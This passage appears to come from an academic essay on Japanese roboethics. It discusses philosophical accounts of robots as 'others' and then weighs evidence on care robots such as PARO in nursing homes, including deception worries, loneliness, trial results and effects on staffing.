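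The American philosopher Don Ihde, who founded postphenomenology, distinguished four relations between people and technology. We look through glasses without noticing them, we read a thermometer to learn about something else, and heating stays in the background. In the fourth relation, we deal with a machine as if it were somebody, as when a cash machine takes the place of a bank clerk. Ihde calls such a machine a quasi-other. It only needs to seem independent and interact with us, so this test is much easier to pass than Tachi's, and some people's cars pass it. But the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek notes that a car is much less of an other than a horse, which may disobey or be frightened by a rabbit.

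Kanemitsu keeps "quasi-other" for things like cars and calls robots "another-other", because he thinks they also change what people do. A reviewer objected that a car does this too, since its flashing fuel gauge prompts the driver to go to a petrol station. Kanemitsu answers that the car's designers expected and wanted this, whereas a robot can change human behaviour in ways that nobody planned.

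The answer doesn't work very well. One of Kanemitsu's main examples of a robot is Kaspar, a child-sized humanoid from the University of Hertfordshire that helps autistic children practise social responses, just as its designers intended. Cars have changed where people live and shop in ways that no car designer planned. Unplanned influence therefore doesn't seem to be what distinguishes robots from cars, though there may well be an important difference between them.

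Husserl's account of empathy falls between Tachi's view and Kanemitsu's. It requires me to see a body as having experiences of its own. This is a stricter condition than Kanemitsu's, because a thing can seem independent without seeming to feel anything. But I don't first have to establish that the thing really has a will, as Tachi's criterion would require.

In the *Logical Investigations*, Husserl gives an example close to an android. A visitor to a waxworks sees an unknown lady beckoning on the stairs, then realises that she is a wax figure. From then on, the visitor sees a figure that represents a lady.

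Aiko Chihira, a Toshiba humanoid robot dressed in a kimono, greeted shoppers at the Mitsukoshi department store in Tokyo in 2015. Husserl's description would fit a customer who took Chihira for a woman and then noticed the mistake. But many customers presumably knew from the start that it was a robot, and some of them may still have returned the greeting as if it came from somebody. Kanemitsu's description fits these customers better.

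The information scientist Rafael Capurro thinks that people who talk like this about robots are fooling themselves. In *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics* (Nakada and Capurro 2013), he says that a robot is a "what" and never a "who", though we act as if it were a self. A "who" shares a world with others and knows that it was born and will die. Capurro adds that a machine that came to understand its own being would no longer be a robot. But this makes his claim true only by definition, and Tachi's worry about machines with wills of their own would still apply to such machines, whatever we called them.

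Ishihara makes none of these comparisons. He takes the term "robots as Others" from Tachi but does not analyse what it would be like to meet one, and Kanemitsu cites neither of them. Still, the comparison shows a limit of Tachi's proposal. Even if engineers leave out will and emotion and make sure that every robot has an identified user, people may still treat the robot as somebody. Tachi's safeguards could help a court decide who is liable for an accident, but they do not control how the people who live with a robot come to regard it.

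### Nakada's objection

Nakada (2012), in *Autonomous Robots and Ba*, objects that Western roboethics concentrates on whether robots are autonomous and neglects the *ba*, or place, in which human and robot meet. The American philosopher John Sullins, for example, counts a robot as autonomous if it is sufficiently independent of its programmers and operators. Nakada replies that whether a robot is autonomous depends on the level at which we look, and lists five levels.

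A walking robot illustrates the first three levels. Seen as a moving object, it walks by itself. Seen as something that acts for a purpose, it depends on the people who decided that it should walk. If we include its surroundings, its gait comes from its legs and the ground together, so the robot is both autonomous and dependent. The fourth level is what human and robot bodies have in common, such as the rhythm-producing circuits that help animals walk and that engineers copy in robots. The fifth is the researcher's standpoint, since a robot can't judge whether it is autonomous and a person always has to do so.

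This is a useful warning against concluding that a robot is responsible because it moves by itself, but it doesn't tell an engineer what to build. It also applies only partly to Ishihara, who discusses responsibility for autonomous robots but gives at least as much space to relations between robots and people. The idea of place would still improve his scheme, in which people's relation with a robot follows directly from what engineers reproduce in it. Ihde once came across a robot in a Japanese department store that told customers where to find things, and suspected that people would soon treat it as an amusing kind of signpost. The same robot in a child's bedroom might be a buddy, although its makers had reproduced the same abilities.

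Nakada doesn't claim that Japan has done better. When Sony launched the robot dog AIBO in 1999, it advertised an "autonomous" robot that acted on its own judgement, and Nakada knows of nobody in Japan who asked what the word meant. In their dialogue, Capurro goes further and says that the Western debate about autonomous robots is irrelevant to the Japanese, because they do not start from an isolated subject facing a world of objects and do not see robots as a threat. Tachi doesn't fit this view well. Writing in Japanese in 2002, two years before the Sanremo symposium launched roboethics in Europe, he was already worried about who would be responsible for a robot with a will of its own.

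## Care robots and the replacement of human care

Ishihara wrote little about nursing-home residents, who are among the people most likely to live with a robot and least able to avoid it, but did help to bring care robots into Japanese roboethics. On 28 November 2009, Ishihara opened a workshop at the University of Tokyo. The announcement (UTCP, 2009) begins by noting that engineers were rapidly developing robots for care and medicine. Takanori Shibata, the maker of PARO, who was then at Japan's Cabinet Office, spoke for half an hour on fitting therapy robots into social systems. According to Ishihara's *2009 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, the speakers and members of the public also discussed the cultural background of robotics and the themes that roboethics should cover. The report gives no conclusions about care.

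In the chapter in Funk and Irrgang, Ishihara worries that some people may depend on robots so heavily that they avoid human company or do without it. His concern is mainly with what users choose. But nursing home residents may also lose company they want because a manager has bought robots and cut staff. Ishihara doesn't discuss that case, though it clearly bears on the question of what human relations people want robots to bring about.

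Tachi's remedy for dependence is to build robots as servants, but it is doubtful that this would work. People can come to depend on a machine simply because it is useful, and the passage Ishihara quotes from Veruggio is about a time when robots are "our servants and house stewards". Dependence can also be physical. Koimizu and Kato (2017) point out in *介護ロボットのELSIを巡る日本の現状とその背景に関する考察* ("ELSI on Elderly Care Robots") that older people who get help with everything lose strength, and then need help with things they used to do alone.

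In a note, Ishihara calls the wearable machine HAL a brilliant achievement but finds its basic philosophy much the same as Mosher's. The note doesn't mention nursing homes. There, a machine that extends human ability may or may not replace human contact, depending on who wears it. A carer who wears the suit to lift a resident is still in the room, but a resident who wears it to walk to the dining room may no longer need anyone's arm. The resident gains independence and loses a short walk in company, an exchange many people would happily make.

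### Three robots in one nursing home

The following example applies Ishihara's scheme of servants, buddies and androids. It is not Ishihara's own.

Suppose Hana, who is 86 and has dementia, lives in a home that buys a lifting aid, a PARO and an android companion. The lifting aid is a servant. Lifting aids are one of the three main types of robot in Japanese nursing homes, according to APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. Until now, two carers have spent ten minutes each morning moving Hana from her bed to a wheelchair. With the machine, one carer can do it, so Hana loses ten minutes with the second carer, who used to chat to her. The second carer could spend the freed time having tea with Hana, or the manager could run the shift with fewer people.

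PARO is a buddy. It is 57 centimetres long and weighs about as much as a small cat, and it moves its flippers, blinks and makes sounds when someone strokes it or talks to it. It most obviously replaces an animal. Most Australian care homes don't let residents keep pets, as *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (2026) explains. It could also replace a person, if the staff leave Hana with PARO when they would otherwise have sat with her. But PARO can take up staff and visitors' time. In the Canadian homes described in *Ethical considerations in the use of social robots for supporting mental health* (2025), relatives, students and staff helped with sessions of 5 to 30 minutes.

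The android is harder to classify. In Ishihara's scheme, engineers build androids to find out what a human being is, and that purpose gives no reason to use one in a nursing home. An android that talked with Hana could replace a visit or a conversation with a person. It might also spare a tired carer from answering the same question repeatedly. If Hana's daughter controlled it from another city, Hana would gain human contact. For now, the android is the most speculative of the three cases. *目標３ ELSI 論点整理* (2025), a review by the Japanese government's science funding agency, JST, of the ethical and legal issues in a large Japanese robotics programme, says that none of the programme's current projects is trying to make robots that look human.

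If Hana has few visitors, most of her contact with people comes while somebody is washing, dressing or lifting her. The lifting aid could therefore reduce her human contact more than the android would, even though the android seems the greatest threat because it imitates a person.

### Deception and lost company

Robert and Linda Sparrow made a similar point in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), probably the best-known attack on robots in aged care. They argue that almost every task in caring for older people involves their social and emotional needs. A robot that cleans the floor, for example, may replace a cleaner who stopped to talk. The Sparrows expect that care homes short of money would use robots to reduce human contact, whatever the engineers intended. They also think it is unethical to replace real social interaction with an imitation. Robert Sparrow had argued in 2002 that people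 gain much from a robot pet only if they deceive themselves about what it is.

The objections about lost company and about deception need separate answers. If a care home buys the robot seal PARO and keeps all its carers, nobody loses human contact, but a resident may still believe the seal is alive.

According to Koimizu and Kato, a person whose judgement is failing may be deceived into taking a robot's programmed movements for spontaneous ones, or may trust whatever it says, and a company could exploit that trust. The danger of manipulation mainly concerns robots that talk, since PARO, for example, can't recommend a product.

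One reply is that people can enjoy something without being deceived by it, as adults enjoy puppets. This is a good answer for residents who know that PARO is a machine, but not for those whose dementia is so severe that nobody can find out what they believe. With them, it seems reasonable to ask at least that the staff say nothing false. In a Japanese trial by Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, the staff announced "PARO is here" and "Please play with PARO", neither of which was false, whatever the residents took PARO to be. The Sparrows would probably still object, because they oppose the imitation as well as the lie.

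Koimizu and Kato also question the standard people use to judge robots. Carers asked them whether robots were really good for residents, but hardly any asked the same about human care, although human carers sometimes neglect, restrain and abuse the people they look after. Some older people would rather have a robot help them use the toilet, because they are embarrassed or feel they are a burden on their families. These points are a strong reply to anyone who thinks human care is always better, but a weaker one to the Sparrows, since the usual remedy for neglect is more and better staff. The toilet example also supports using robot servants for intimate tasks, where human contact may be unwelcome, but not using robots to replace conversation.

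Residents' own wishes are less clear. In a 2013 government survey that Koimizu and Kato cite, 59.8 per cent of respondents wanted to use robots in care or leaned that way. But they also heard complaints that engineers and officials were going ahead without listening enough to carers and the people they look after. Koimizu and Kato suspect this is partly because the government promotes care robots to help industry as well as to improve care.

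### Are robot users lonely?

The debate about comforting robots usually assumes that the people who use them are lonely. In *ロボットユーザーへのステレオタイプ・偏見の問題* ("Stereotypes and Prejudice against Robot Users"), Kureha (2024) says this assumption is often a prejudice about old age. One example is the woman who showed the cherry blossom to a robot in the park, whom Okada and Matsumoto saw as a symbol of a society without human ties. Kureha replies that, for all they knew, she was a former engineer who ran a technology company, knew that the robot was a machine and didn't mind being watched.

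Kureha distinguishes loneliness, a painful feeling, from isolation, a lack of relationships that makes daily life difficult. In Japan, isolation is a problem among older people, who make up a large share of those who die alone. But a 2021 meta-analysis found that about one older person in four felt lonely at all, that severe and lasting loneliness was rare, and that loneliness did not increase with age. In a 2022 Japanese government survey, people in their twenties and thirties were the most likely to say they were often or always lonely. In another study, nearly 70 per cent of older people did not expect a robot to make them less lonely.

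These figures are a good reason not to pity every old person with a robot. They are less useful for deciding what to do in a nursing home, because they describe older people in general and residents with dementia may well be lonelier. Kureha accepts that some older people are lonely and that it makes sense to look for ways to help them.

The worry that robots will make people lonely is close to the one Ishihara describes. Kureha compares it with the Japanese scare about "game brain", the claim that video games damage the brain, which spread widely without good evidence. Kureha does not deny that some uses of robots could harm relationships, but wants researchers to specify which ones and give evidence. Although Kureha is not writing about Ishihara, the point also applies to Ishihara's chapter, which gives no evidence that robots make people avoid one another. Ishihara raises dependence only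 as a possibility, which is a fair reason to investigate it but not to call robot users addicts.

However, Kazuyoshi Wada and Takanori Shibata reported in 2006 that residents of a care home interacted more with one another after PARO arrived. Shibata makes PARO, so an independent study would be better evidence, but the result is plausible because the robot seal could give residents something to talk about.

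Yamazaki-Skov (2024) develops this idea in *Phenomenological reduction with robotic media to relearn how to encounter others*, which proposes using robots as media between people. People with dementia are isolated partly because others stay away. Those others assume that the person won't understand, or don't know how to behave, so they stop asking what the person thinks. "Phenomenological reduction" is Husserl's method of suspending what we ordinarily assume about a thing in order to attend to how it appears. Presumably the visitor has to do this. A grandson who has decided that Hana no longer understands anything might hold PARO with her, notice that she jokes about it, and start talking to her again.

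This idea is Yamazaki-Skov's, not Ishihara's, and it comes closer to a phenomenology of care robots than anything else discussed here. In Ishihara's terms, the robot would be something like a mirror, though the grandson would learn about his grandmother and not about human beings in general. The proposal is attractive, but the short abstract reports no experiment. A visitor might also talk to the robot and ignore Hana.

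### What the trials of PARO show

Wendy Moyle and colleagues ran a trial of PARO with 415 residents who had dementia, in 28 Australian nursing homes. They randomly assigned each home to PARO, to a plush toy that looked like PARO, or to usual care. According to the review *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, residents given PARO or the toy had it for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week for ten weeks, with nobody leading the session.

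PARO made no clear difference to agitation on the researchers' questionnaire, but in video recordings residents engaged more with PARO than with the toy. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, combined the PARO trial's agitation results with those of three other care-robot trials. On average, the robots reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.71), so the true average effect could be a moderate reduction or nothing.

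Moyle's trial did not test whether PARO could replace human care. All the residents continued to receive ordinary care, and the researchers compared PARO with a toy, not with a human visitor. Still, the results give little support to the hope that 45 minutes a week with PARO would calm residents enough to reduce the number of carers needed. An earlier Australian trial came closer to testing replacement by comparing PARO with a reading group. Inoue and colleagues report that the residents with PARO enjoyed themselves more. This supports using PARO as an activity, but residents who enjoy time with a robot may still want to see their families.

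The trial by Inoue and colleagues is more relevant because the researchers asked staff to limit their involvement. It took place in six Japanese group homes, where people with dementia live together in small units. The staff put PARO on a table in the common room for an hour, either once or three times a week, and helped residents only to reach it or take turns. After a month, the researchers compared the two groups, which had 85 residents in total.

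The staff's burden score, which measures how hard they find it to cope with residents' symptoms, improved by 3.29 points more with three sessions than with one, on a scale that runs to 60 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). The difference in residents' symptoms, 1.98 points, was not statistically significant. The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the trial well short of the planned 147 residents, and there was no group without PARO. The head care workers who filled in the questionnaires presumably knew how often their home used it, and Shibata co-wrote the paper. The result still suggests that PARO may give carers some relief even when they don't run the sessions. The researchers did not measure whether the carers spent that hour with other residents, did paperwork or rested.

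Kim and Jeon pooled evidence from 34 randomised studies of care robots, with 2,476 people in 17 countries, including children as well as older adults. Of seven outcomes, only overall neuropsychiatric symptoms, a broad measure that covers problems such as delusions and apathy, improved significantly. That result came from six studies, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. Depression and quality of life did not improve significantly. Kim and Jeon conclude that robots should "augment, rather than substitute for" human care. This is sensible advice, but the trials support it only indirectly. They show that the benefits of adding a robot are small or uncertain, and a care home that also removed human carers would have even less reason to expect good results.

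An older pooled analysis by Ong and colleagues had slightly better results. *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025), a review of reviews, reports that it found less agitation and more social interaction across 14 studies, with no change in quality of life. The researchers measured social interaction by watching people's faces, movements and speech, so some of it may have been with the robot, which makes the result weaker evidence against the Sparrows.

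### Robots and the number of carers

The Sparrows' prediction that homes would use robots to reduce human contact is partly economic, and Japanese nursing homes are a good place to test it. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston used surveys of which robots each home had and what tasks the robots did. Homes that adopted robots employed more people and kept them longer, especially care workers on non-regular contracts. Carers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. The homes also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying or sitting too long in one position.

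This is roughly the opposite of what the Sparrows feared, but the robots may not be the cause, since a well-run home may both buy robots and keep its staff happy. Eggleston, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this problem by comparing Japanese regions that subsidised robots more or less generously. If the subsidies affected staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, the comparison should reveal the robots' effect. The researchers again found that homes with robots had less difficulty keeping staff and employed more carers and nurses on flexible contracts. The method would mislead if the generous regions also helped nursing homes in other ways.

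In a brief on the 2025 study, Lee and colleagues also report more falls in nursing homes with mobility robots, which help residents move about. They suggest that frail residents may fall when they try to do more for themselves. An early version of the subsidy study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), found that robots lowered the monthly pay of regular nurses. The authors think the lower pay is consistent with a lighter workload.

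More staff does not always mean more company, either. The anthropologist James Wright, whose 2023 book Kureha cites, found that care robots had spread more slowly in Japan than the government hoped because they increased labour costs. If robots need people to move, charge, clean and supervise them, a home could hire more carers without Hana seeing any more of them. The shift towards "human touch" tasks suggests that staff in the homes Lee and colleagues studied were not only looking after robots. Their findings are also more relevant to lifting aids and monitoring systems than to PARO or an android, so they are evidence against the fear that servants will replace carers, but not much evidence about buddies.

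JST notes that managers of care homes want robots because they cannot find staff, whereas many workers are wary of machines and fear for their jobs. It expects that by 2050 Japan may have to accept robots because there will be too few workers. Hana might then be better off with a robot than with nobody, even if a robot is worse than a carer. The Sparrows could fairly answer that the number of carers depends partly on how much a society is willing to pay them.
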